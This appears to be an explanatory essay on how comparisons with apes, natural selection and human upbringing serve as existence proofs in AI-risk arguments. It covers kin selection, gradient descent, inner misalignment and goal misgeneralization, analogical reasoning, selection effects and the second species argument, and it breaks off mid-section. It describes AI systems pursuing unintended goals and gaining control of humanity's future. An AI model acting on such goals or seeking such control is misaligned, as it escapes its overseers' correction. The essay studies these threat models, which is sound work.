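# Humans, chimpanzees and evolution as existence proofs in arguments about AI risk

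## The comparisons and the terms they use

Nobody has seen people live alongside machines far more intelligent than they are, so writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often turn to the history of life and to human childhood for cases that resemble that situation in some respect. They offer such a case as an existence proof, an actual example showing that things of its kind are possible. Three comparisons recur.

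One comparison is between humans and other apes. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but the survival of wild gorillas and chimpanzees now depends mostly on human decisions. Writers who use this comparison take it as proof that greater intelligence can give one kind of creature control over another, and they worry that AI could gain similar control over humans. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page that collects versions of this reasoning, uses the name "second species argument" for it ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future).

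Another comparison is between natural selection and human goals. For millions of years, selection favoured the human ancestors who left the most descendants, but the humans it produced want friendship, music and sweet food, and often decide to have no children. Writers offer this as proof that a process can select for one thing and still produce a mind that pursues others.

The remaining comparison is with human upbringing and kindness. A newborn does not love anyone in particular, but most children grow up to love their families, and some adults care a good deal about strangers, or about animals that have no power over them. People who use this comparison, usually as a reason for hope, take it to prove that a mind that learns its values from experience can come to care about others.

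All of this borrows from evolutionary biology and from machine learning, and the arguments are hard to follow without a few definitions from each.

### Natural selection and inclusive genetic fitness

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more or less common in a population because of their effects on survival and reproduction. It occurs when individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. A trait spreads because it helped earlier generations survive and reproduce. Selection cannot preserve a trait for its future usefulness or remove one for its future harm.

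A small model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* illustrates natural selection's lack of foresight. Organisms meet in pairs. Some are altruists, which reduce their own reproductive fitness (roughly, expected offspring) to help their partner, and the rest are selfish. When the partner is an altruist, an altruist gets 11 units of fitness and a selfish organism gets 20. When the partner is selfish, an altruist gets 0 and a selfish organism gets 5. A selfish organism therefore does better than an altruist whoever its partner is. If pairs form at random and offspring take after their parent, a single selfish mutant in a population of altruists is enough for the selfish type to spread until no altruists remain. Selection favours the better reproducers in every generation, yet average fitness falls from about 11 to 5, less than half its original level.

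Altruism does exist in nature, though. Vervet monkeys give alarm calls that draw a predator's attention to the caller, and sterile worker ants spend their lives caring for the queen's offspring. In the same model, altruism can spread if altruists mostly meet other altruists, because they then collect 11s while the selfish organisms collect 5s. For this to happen, help must go disproportionately to others who carry the genes for helping, and kinship is the most important way this comes about.

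The biologist William Hamilton made the idea exact in 1964. His rule, in its simplest form, holds that selection favours a gene for altruistic behaviour when

*rB* > *C*

where *C* is the cost to the altruist, *B* is the benefit to the recipient, both in units of reproductive fitness, and *r* is the coefficient of relatedness. That coefficient is the probability that the two animals share a gene at a given place in the genome because both inherited copies of it from a common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, and for parents and their offspring. For grandparents and grandchildren it is 1/4, and for full cousins 1/8.

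If a monkey's alarm call leaves it with one fewer offspring on average but lets a full sibling have three more, then *rB* is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. That is more than the one offspring lost, so a gene for calling spreads. If the call instead lets a cousin have three more, *rB* is 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 and the gene dies out. The gene would spread only if the call let the cousin have more than eight extra offspring.

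An organism's inclusive genetic fitness is its own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of others, each effect weighted by *r*. The monkey that calls for its sibling changes its inclusive fitness by −1 + 1.5, a gain of half an offspring. The monkey that calls for its cousin loses 0.625. A sterile ant, whose personal fitness is zero, can still increase its inclusive fitness by helping its relatives reproduce. Writers on AI mean inclusive genetic fitness when they discuss what evolution "optimized for". From here on, "fitness" on its own also means inclusive genetic fitness.

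Kin selection doesn't require an animal to understand kinship. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it works even in animals that cannot tell relatives from strangers, so long as the animals they help are usually relatives. Many birds, for example, feed whatever young are in their nest. Those young are usually their own, though cuckoos exploit this behavior by laying their eggs in other birds' nests.

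### Gradient descent, training criteria and misalignment

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Large models have billions of them. Training starts from random weights, so the output is useless at first. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes what happens next. The network receives an input and produces an output, and an automatic procedure then adjusts each weight slightly, depending on whether that weight raised or lowered the probability of the right answer. After billions of repetitions, the outputs become reliably good.

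The usual procedure is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces a measured error. For a single weight *w*, the rule is

new *w* = old *w* − (step size) × (slope of the error at the old *w*)

where the slope is the rate at which the error changes as *w* increases. A toy network with one weight is enough to show it at work. Let the network multiply its input by *w*, let the input be 2 and the right answer 6, and let the error be the square of the difference between output and answer. With *w* at 1 the output is 2 and the error is 16. The slope there is −16, which means that a larger *w* would lower the error. With a step size of 0.05, *w* moves up by 0.8 to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the error 5.76. One more step takes *w* to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07, and further steps bring *w* ever closer to 3, where the error vanishes.

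Real training does this for all the weights at once, over a huge number of examples. Engineers do not choose the final values, and they generally cannot predict from the finished weights how the system will behave in new situations.

Natural selection and gradient descent both involve a training criterion, the quantity by which an optimizing process selects or adjusts what it produces. In evolution the criterion is fitness. In machine learning it may be a loss, which is a measure of error that training reduces, as in the toy example, or a reward, which is a score for behaviour that training increases. In reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, a system acts and receives a score, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a chatbot, the score can reflect how much people approve of its answers.

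Neuroscientists also use the term "reward", and the comparison with human upbringing depends on their usage. Brains have innate reward circuitry, which makes certain experiences, such as a sweet taste, reinforcing and so steers what a person learns after birth. Natural selection shaped this circuitry, but the learning takes place within one lifetime.

Misalignment is a difference between the goals a system pursues and those its designers intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes this more precise by distinguishing the purpose for which someone optimized a thing from what the thing itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap's designer searched through possible shapes to find one that would keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. A neural network could be like the cap,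 or it could contain a search of its own, comparing possible plans and picking those that score well by some internal standard. A network of the second sort has a goal in a fairly literal sense, though programmers did not write it down; it emerged in training because it happened to produce good performance.

Their example of how this can go wrong is a system trained in mazes, where it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so "go to the door" and "go to the red thing" earn the same reward, and the score cannot show which goal the system has learned. If the system is then placed in mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may still head for the doors. Or it may navigate just as skilfully to the red objects, in which case its abilities have carried over to the new mazes but the intended goal has not. Researchers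 now call this second outcome goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish outer alignment, which means making the training criterion match what the designers wanted, from inner alignment, which means making the goal the system ends up with match that criterion. The maze is a failure of inner alignment, since rewarding the system for reaching doors was a good statement of the task.

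Evolution has no designers whose intentions organisms could depart from, so writers who apply the word "misalignment" to it use the word more broadly, to mean a difference between what organisms pursue and what increases their fitness.

### How the comparisons entered the debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the ape comparison early on. In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), Yudkowsky (2006) described *Homo sapiens* as a "first mover" with chimpanzees as close cousins, and raised the possibility that the future of life from Earth would depend mainly on the first mind to cross some key threshold of intelligence.

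MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay by Yudkowsky from the same period, describes human evolution from an outside observer's point of view. Five million years ago the ruling predators had teeth and claws, and their prey had shells, horns and poison. The ancestors of humans, whom the essay calls "Squishy Things", had soft fingers and no weapons, and an observer would have laughed at the idea that they might one day manipulate DNA or set off a nuclear explosion. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought that an AI could do nothing of interest over the internet until somebody built it a robot body. He also objected to equating intelligence with book learning, and argued that the word should call to mind whatever put footprints on the Moon. In a long 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he went back to the hominid record and discussed the returns on cumulative selection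 pressure.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the comparison to a much larger public. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humanity would likewise come to depend on a machine superintelligence. He added that humans have the advantage of making the first move. He put the point another way in a 2015 remark that AI Impacts reproduces, saying that chimpanzees had reasons to switch humanity off but never did, because humans can anticipate threats and plan around them.

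In *Human Compatible* (2019), published five years after Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Stuart Russell named this worry the "gorilla problem." The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines with substantially greater intelligence. The passage, which Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes at length, begins about ten million years ago, when the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Russell supposes that gorillas, if they could speak, would take a very negative view of how that turned out. The phrase "second species" makes a similar comparison. In 2020 the researcher Richard Ngo warned that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth, and in 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote, "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans."

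In June 2019, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger and colleagues, put the evolution comparison in technical terms. It treats evolution as an optimizer that produced human brains, which are themselves optimizers. The objective stored in a brain differs from fitness, so people who pursue it in novel ways, such as by deciding not to have children, can do very badly by evolution's measure. A footnote calls the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". An older term for the same worry, "optimization daemons", had already come out of discussions about humans and evolution. In April 2022, Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* explained the paper to general readers, again using evolution as the example.

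That same year the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that people come to care about particular things in the world, including dogs and one another, and that the process in the brain that causes this over a lifetime must have an explanation. They proposed that researchers who want to shape what an AI cares about should study that process first. They treated the way a person learns values after birth as the relevant precedent, and gave little weight to evolution's failure to make humans pursue fitness.

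Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, combined the two more worrying comparisons in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a summary by AI Frontiers, they use the human taste for sugar, which calorie-free sucralose can now satisfy, to argue that training will not reliably give an AI the drives its makers want. They then point out that people destroy orangutans' forests for the land, even though most people wish orangutans well.

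The evolution comparison uses what selection did to humans as a precedent for what training might do to a machine. It is sometimes grouped with a different claim, that selection will act on AI systems themselves. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems will vary, compete and be copied, so selection will come to favour selfish ones.

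## What a single real case proves

An existence proof rests on the inference that if something has happened, it can happen. Medieval logicians expressed this in the maxim *ab esse ad posse valet consequentia* ("from being to possibility, the inference holds"), and the inference is also valid in standard modern logics of possibility. Something is possible if it is true in at least one of the ways the world could be, and the way the world actually is must be one of them.

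The inference is mainly useful for refutation. A claim that something is impossible covers every possible case, so one counterexample refutes it, however rare or odd. The roboticist Hans Moravec used flight this way in the 1970s. He wrote that birds, bats and insects had clearly demonstrated that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it, and he thought evolved intelligence should give people similar confidence that they could build intelligent machines. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote the passage and then ask how far the history of life supports that confidence.

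A pigeon refutes the claim that nothing heavier than air can fly, but it has no bearing on the claim that a steam engine is too heavy to lift itself and a passenger. What an existence proof shows depends on how one describes the case, and many problems with existence proofs about AI arise because the description changes partway through the argument.

### Descriptions and grades of possibility

A real case proves that whatever is true of it is possible. The human brain is a generally intelligent physical system, so physical systems can be generally intelligent. The brain also grew from a fertilised egg, with a genome that natural selection had shaped over a very long time, and then learned for years among other people, so general intelligence can arise that way too. Neither description includes a training method such as gradient descent. The claim that such a method will never produce general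 intelligence may well be wrong, but the brain alone doesn't disprove it.

A related mistake is to assume that what one member of a class can do, another can do too. Some vertebrates can fly, but this gives no reason to expect that a tortoise can. Evolution is an optimizing process, and it produced minds whose goals differ from the criterion it optimized for, so an optimizing process can do this. To say the same of gradient descent, a writer must also claim that whatever caused the difference in evolution is present in training, which it may not be.

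Possibility also comes in grades. A state of affairs is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. It is feasible if somebody can bring it about with particular methods and the time and resources available. A bridge from Lisbon to New York is logically and physically possible, but no engineer could build one today. Other grades fall in between, such as biological possibility. Weber (2025), in *Modeling the Biologically Possible*, notes that everything biologically possible is physically possible, but not the reverse.

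A single real case proves that something is both logically and physically possible. It proves much less about feasibility, only that whatever produced the case had the means to do so, and those means may be far greater than anyone else's. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to re-run the evolution of nervous systems. They put the number of insect neurons alive at any time at about 10²⁴, multiplied by ten to include other animals, and calculated what it would take to simulate a billion years of evolution with that many neurons in one year. The result was between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how finely the simulation represents a neuron. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶, and they judged that even another century of progress at the usual pace would not close the gap.

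Engineers have not had to repeat evolution's process. They train networks by gradient descent and can skip most of what evolution had to do. Computers run on mains electricity, for example, so nobody needs to reinvent the chemistry by which cells obtain energy. Much of natural selection also acted on things other than intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste could plausibly reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but could not say whether the number was 5, 10 or 25. The evolution of intelligence therefore doesn't by itself show whether engineers can realistically build it, because that depends on how their methods compare with evolution's.

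### Showing that something can happen and explaining how

People often respond to an existence proof by asking, "But how could that have happened?" The philosopher of history William Dray called the answer to such a question a how-possibly explanation. His 1957 chapter *Explaining Why and Explaining How* gives the example of a radio broadcast of a baseball game in Victoria, British Columbia. The announcer said a long fly ball was going to hit high up on the fence, then reported that the centre fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high couldn't understand how he had reached it. The spectators knew that he had run up the ladder of the scorekeeper's high platform at the rear of centre field.

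The listeners trusted the announcer, so they already had their existence proof. They could not see how the catch was compatible with what they believed about fences and fielders. Learning about the ladder removed their reason for thinking the catch impossible, and Dray holds that this completes the explanation, even if nobody knows the fielder's motives or whether fielders regularly make catches from the platform. He contrasts this "how-possibly" explanation with explaining "why-necessarily", which shows that the event had to happen in the circumstances. A how-possibly explanation may supply just one missing condition. In Dray's historical example, the decision to dissolve the English parliament of 1640 is puzzling because the powerful Earl of Strafford opposed it, and the missing condition is that he arrived late at the meeting.

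Philosophers of biology have argued over whether such explanations are complete. David Resnik held in 1991 that they are inherently incomplete but useful because they set an agenda for research. Patrick Forber tried in 2010 to recover Dray's position, and Pearson (2018), who recounts the dispute, defends a new version of that position. On either view, the ladder doesn't show how often such catches happen.

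Proving that something is possible differs from explaining how it is possible, and *How to Explain How-Possibly* requires any account of such explanations to respect this difference. *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* distinguishes explanations that revise a person's beliefs until an event no longer contradicts them from explanations that offer a potential account of how the event comes about.

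Natural selection produced people who choose to have no children, which proves that an optimizing process can create a mind with other goals. The maze that Hubinger and colleagues described offers a possible explanation. Every door in it is red, so the training score could not distinguish between two goals. Someone who found the evolutionary case baffling might find it natural after hearing about the maze. They would then have good reason to include "the system learned a different goal" among the hypotheses that tests of a real system should try to distinguish, but they would still not know how often it is true.

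### When one case is evidence about another

A writer has to reason by analogy to apply a conclusion about humans to a machine that does not exist yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls the familiar case the source and the other the target. The writer infers from their known similarities that they share some further feature. The conclusion can be modal, meaning that the hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously and investigated, without any claim about how plausible it is. It can also be probabilistic, meaning that the hypothesis has become more likely.

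In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" they had living creatures on them. Susan Stebbing later found the argument "not unplausible", given how little it concludes. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it, because people knew so little about other conditions there that might matter to life. These verdicts can be reconciled, because Reid's similarities might justify pointing a telescope at Mars and still be useless for estimating how many planets have life.

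Counting similarities does not help much in judging an analogy. The encyclopedia discusses an inference from microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes to simple life on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than ancient Mars does. But cold hinders life, so this extra similarity weakens the inference, and the Antarctic microbes are a better reason to expect life on ancient Mars than on Mars today.

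The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed in 2010 that a good analogical argument must meet two conditions. The first, which he calls prior association, is a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature that the argument carries over to the target. The second, potential for generalization, is that there is reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess by analogy that, of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To test this guess by Bartha's method, one would write out the proof for rectangles, list everything it uses, and check whether any of it is known to fail in three dimensions. To apply the method to evolution and AI, a writer would have to say what in human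 evolution caused the gap between goals and fitness, and then look for it in training. Bartha claims only that an argument that passes supports the modal conclusion.

*Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, which builds on Bartha's model, sorts the support that analogies can give into grades. It calls a hypothesis plausible if its initial probability is not negligible. An observation confirms the hypothesis incrementally if it raises that probability, and strongly if the probability ends up above some high threshold. The grade depends on what people know about the link between the two cases. In the nineteenth century, the engineer William Froude could predict the drag on a full-sized ship from a small model because he had found a law that covered both.

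Research on spinal muscular atrophy, a disease in which motor neurons die, shows how much work it can take to link an animal case to the human one. In humans, faults in one gene cause the disease, and a second, imperfect backup gene affects how fast the neurons die. Mice have no backup gene. A mouse with two faulty copies of the main gene dies as an embryo, and one with a normal copy stays healthy, so mice never develop the disease naturally, even though 99% of human genes have a counterpart in mice. Researchers therefore delete one copy of the mouse gene and alter the other to resemble the human backup. Those mice do fall ill, and studying them has helped to produce treatments for people. Researchers had to reproduce the cause of the disease because the general similarity between mice and humans was not enough.

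The paper also describes a thought experiment in which someone tosses a coin to decide how to fill two boxes. On heads, each box gets a coin biased towards heads, and on tails, each gets one biased towards tails. Someone then takes one box out of sight, opens the other and tosses the coin inside, which lands heads. To add some numbers, suppose that the first toss was fair and that a biased coin lands on its favoured side four times in five. The probability that the coin in the removed box favours heads then rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If a separate toss had decided the contents of each box, the probability would have stayed at 0.5, because the coin in one box would give no evidence about the coin in the other.

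The original argument was about black holes, whose predicted Hawking radiation can't be detected from Earth, and laboratory systems that imitate them. Machines far more intelligent than people can't be examined either, because nobody has one. Without some account of what links such machines to humans, the human case doesn't make them any more or less probable.

### A worked example

A numerical example shows the difference between ruling out impossibility and learning a rate. Let *p* be the rate at which some class of training processes yields systems with unintended goals. Suppose someone gives a 30% probability to *p* = 0, meaning that unintended goals are impossible, and spreads the remaining 70% evenly over the rates between 0 and 1. The average of the even spread is 0.5, so the expected rate is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. This is also the probability they should give to unintended goals in the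 next system from the class.

Suppose first that a real case turns up and shows only that *p* is not zero. The person must drop the 30% they had put on *p* being zero, and the rest of their belief scales up from 70% to 100% without changing shape. The expected rate rises to 0.50. All of that rise comes from ruling out zero, so someone who had never thought the thing impossible would not have changed their estimate.

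Suppose instead that somebody found the case by picking a process at random from the class and looking at what it produced. That person would find unintended goals nine times in ten if *p* is 0.9 and once in ten if *p* is 0.1, so finding them favours high rates over low ones. To update, the person multiplies their belief in each rate by that rate and rescales the total to 100%. The expected rate becomes two-thirds.

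A skeptic might agree that there is a 30% chance of impossibility but think that the rate, if it isn't zero, is probably small. Beta distributions, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1, can represent this view of the rate. Beta(*a*, *b*) has an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the even spread is Beta(1, 1). The skeptic's curve, Beta(1, 9), is highest near zero and has an average of 0.1. One random draw that shows unintended goals adds 1 to *a*, which raises the skeptic's average to 2/11, or about 0.18.

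| Belief about *p* if it is not zero | Expected rate at the start | After ruling out "impossible" | After one random, fully relevant case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Skeptic's Beta(1, 9) | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Both people accept the same proof and update correctly, but one ends up expecting unintended goals in two out of three systems and the other in fewer than one in five. They disagreed before they saw the case, and one case is far too little evidence to settle the disagreement.

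Evolution is not a random draw from the ways of training an AI, and it is debatable whether it belongs in that class at all. One rough way to allow for this is a relevance weight, a number *w* from 0 to 1 for how much a case of one kind counts as evidence about another kind. A case with weight *w* adds *w* to *a* instead of 1, so that the new expected rate is

(*a* + *w*) / (*a* + *b* + *w*)

With a weight of 0.2 and an even spread that already excludes "impossible", the expected rate rises only from 0.50 to 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55. The skeptic's rises from 0.10 to about 0.12. "Impossible" has to be excluded beforehand and on other grounds, because the formula in effect multiplies the belief in each rate *p* by *p* to the power *w*, which is zero at *p* = 0 for any positive weight *w*. Even a barely relevant case would therefore eliminate the belief in impossibility, which it plainly should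 not do.

Neither the 0.2 nor the 30% comes from a measurement. The example also assumes that the class has a definite rate and that people's beliefs about that rate are fairly spread out, and the second assumption greatly affects the result. The encyclopedia reports that Nancy Cartwright and W. V. Quine both accept that a single instance can sometimes justify a generalization, for example about a natural kind. One good measurement of a pure metal's melting point is enough for all samples of it. Someone who thinks unintended goals are like that, and puts half their belief on a rate of 0.01 and half on a rate of 0.99, should raise their estimate from 0.50 to 0.98 after one random, fully relevant case. So it is reasonable to treat one case as nearly decisive only if there is some reason to think that training processes are all alike in this respect.

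The word "random" matters just as much. Suppose somebody searches ten processes from the class for one with unintended goals, finds at least one, and reports only that the search succeeded. The search was likely to succeed unless the rate was very low, so its success gives little information about the rate. Starting from the even spread, the expected rate rises from 0.50 to 0.54, whereas a single random draw that had unintended goals would raise it to 0.67. If the search covered a hundred processes, the expected rate rises to about 0.505, hardly more than if we had learned only that the rate isn't zero.

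### Observation selection effects

Philosophers call a bias an observation selection effect when it arises because people could observe a case, or would have picked it out, only if it turned out a certain way. A successful search is one source of this bias. It can also arise without a search, when the observers owe their own existence to the outcome. Shulman and Bostrom's paper is about an example of this second kind that bears directly on AI.

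Shulman and Bostrom start from an argument David Chalmers made in 2010. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, so people can probably produce human-level AI before long, and probably will. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this argument needs the premise that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, and they describe two scenarios to test whether human existence supports it. In "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent life. In "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces intelligent life. But in both scenarios, every civilization that looks back will find that evolution produced its ancestors. Human evolution therefore proves that intelligence can evolve but,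 on the face of it, doesn't show whether it does so on most planets with life or almost none.

Whether that settles the question depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. To introduce the two main positions, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people on heads or a thousand on tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, here the people in the rooms. On heads, all of them are in the first ten rooms, and on tails only 1% are, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is itself evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you look at the room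 number. Seeing the number cancels that advantage, so heads and tails are equally likely.

Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that humans evolved doesn't favor either scenario, because all such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, it overwhelmingly favors the easy scenario. That scenario contains about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, so its odds rise by that factor. A follower of SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence made the hard scenario a trillion trillion times as probable. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no empirical evidence. SIA also implies that anyone who assigns a positive probability to there being infinitely many observers like us should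 be certain of it.

For those who reject the self-indication assumption (SIA), the most useful evidence comes from species outside the human line of descent, because observers could have existed even if those species had not evolved intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use. Crows, whose line split from the human one about 300 million years ago, also make tools. One captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food. If these abilities were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect them to have evolved several times on one planet.

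Shulman and Bostrom caution that octopus intelligence may rest on a design that cannot scale up to a human level, much as a chess program cannot do other work. They add that the wormlike ancestor may have had some obscure feature that was extraordinarily unlikely to evolve and that all its intelligent descendants needed. Finally, there is no second species with human-level intelligence as evidence that the last stage of its evolution was easy, though that may be because the first such species tends to occupy the niche and drive its rivals extinct.

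Timing gives further evidence about how improbable the evolution of intelligence was. Robin Hanson imagined people who each have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where we hear only about those who succeed. The successful people spend roughly the same time on each hard lock, whether its expected time was ten hours or a million years, and they have about that much time left at the end. The Earth took over four billion years to produce humans and may stay habitable for about another billion. A long chain of extremely improbable steps would tend to leave much less time. On Hanson's calculation, with seven such steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early. The same model implies with high confidence that at most one such step has occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor.

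Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, without SIA, the evidence is still consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve. But the evidence rules out many particular ways it might have been hard, especially after the first nervous systems appeared. They think the evidence should still raise people's confidence that human-level AI is feasible, though they don't try to say by how much.

This selection effect distorts judgments about how easily intelligence arises, but not necessarily judgments about what intelligent creatures want. Beings who cared only about leaving descendants could presumably also wonder about their origins, and they would find that their goal matched what evolution had selected for. Human observers were therefore not bound to find a gap between goals and fitness. A more ordinary worry is that writers chose the human case because the gap is so striking there, but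 humans are the only species with human-level intelligence, so a writer who wanted such a species had no other option.

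## The view that human dominance over apes shows the power of intelligence

Human evolution proves that general intelligence can arise. People who make the second species argument care more about what intelligence did for humans than about how it arose. In the version that AI Impacts sets out, humans dominate other animals because of their superior cognitive abilities, so when people and animals want the same land, the people tend to get it. AI will eventually surpass humans in these abilities, according to this version, and humans will then lose control over the future, which will lose most of its value. However, a species could lose control of its future and still have a good one.

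Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, gave the argument its name and broke it into four claims. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI whose abilities are about as broad as a person's.) He thinks there is a significant chance that all four will come true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
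3. Their goals will conflict with human goals.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

Each claim assumes the ones before it. Someone who gave each an 80% chance on that assumption would give all four together about 41%. Ngo is most confident that people will build such AIs and least confident that the AIs will be agents with large-scale goals. What happened to the apes mainly supports the last claim, that highly intelligent AIs with conflicting goals would end up in control. It doesn't support the claim about building AIs, because chimpanzees did not set out to build humans, or the claim about goals, because animals were struggling to survive long before any of them were intelligent. Ngo says that humans owe their success to a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as to intelligence.

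Ngo doesn't think people need to settle these doubts before they act. He borrows an example from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within a century. The message might be fake and the aliens might be friendly, but it would still make sense to put a lot of work into preparing for them.

### A small biological difference and a large difference in power

Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, sharing 95% of their genetic material according to Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017). Yet humans have walked on the Moon, and they decide whether to log the forests where chimpanzees live. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that human brains were responsible for complex social organization as well as technology and science. Organizing large groups also takes intelligence, and this ability probably did more than algebra to put humans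 in charge.

The less intelligent party may also fail to see what the other is doing. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to somebody in 1517. They could study every part and still not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how temperature and pressure are related. He thinks the gap between a human and a chimpanzee is similar but much larger.

Yudkowsky was answering François Chollet, a deep-learning engineer who had argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs design ever better AIs and quickly leave people far behind, is impossible. One of Chollet's reasons was that people with extraordinarily high IQs do not take over the world, or even live especially unusual lives. Yudkowsky replied that people differ too little for this to prove much. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, and half the population had each one, only about one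 person in a thousand would have all ten. Selection would then have little opportunity to favour the full set. Complex mental machinery must therefore be common to nearly everyone in a species, and Einstein had much the same machinery as his neighbours. Because people are small variations on one design, comparing them doesn't show what a different design could do.

In *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Haas (2015) quotes a 2015 talk in which Bostrom made a related point. Bostrom said that most people picture a scale of intelligence with the village idiot at one end and Einstein far away at the other. He thinks the two are close together on any scale that also includes mice and machines.

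Yudkowsky's standard reply to arguments that superhuman AI is impossible is to ask why they don't also show that humans could never do much better than chimpanzees. Chollet, for example, wrote that a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them, and that every mind is limited by its environment. Both claims may be true, but they were presumably also true of humans' ape ancestors, and humans still came to outdo other apes. Here the human case works as a counterexample, which is the best use of an existence proof. Yudkowsky said he was judging Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

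The comparison with apes shows that intelligence can exceed the chimpanzee level, but not that it can exceed the human level. Yudkowsky cites machines as evidence that it can. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself, and in three days it was far better than any human. No person could have worked out so much alone. Go is a narrow case because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, but the result does refute the general principle that the best human performance is the limit of what is possible. Chollet also argued that human power lies more in civilization than in individual brains, and the Go result doesn't settle that dispute.

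### What "intelligence" means in the comparison

The comparison is now familiar well outside specialist debates. In July 2026 Elon Musk told *The Economist* that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten. With so large a gap in intelligence, he said, "it's hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge" (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). In another interview that year he supposed that there might be a million times more digital than biological intelligence, and concluded, "So I hope the AI is nice to us" (Semana, *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial*).

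Musk talks about intelligence as if it were a quantity that could be added up. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects to this way of talking, which he had often heard on political podcasts. He says the gorilla comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness but doesn't show which abilities would make people helpless before a machine. A speaker goes from "better at a task" to "generally smarter", and then to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing", without arguing for either step. Brock wants to know what the machine can do and how those abilities would give it power over people who may oppose it.

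Brock acknowledges that serious definitions of intelligence exist, but they describe different abilities. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Bostrom's working definition is roughly skill at finding means to an end. Ngo starts from AI researcher Shane Legg's definition, the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. A system could do well by one of these definitions and badly by another. A calculator is better at sums than any person, as AI Impacts points out, but it doesn't dominate people.

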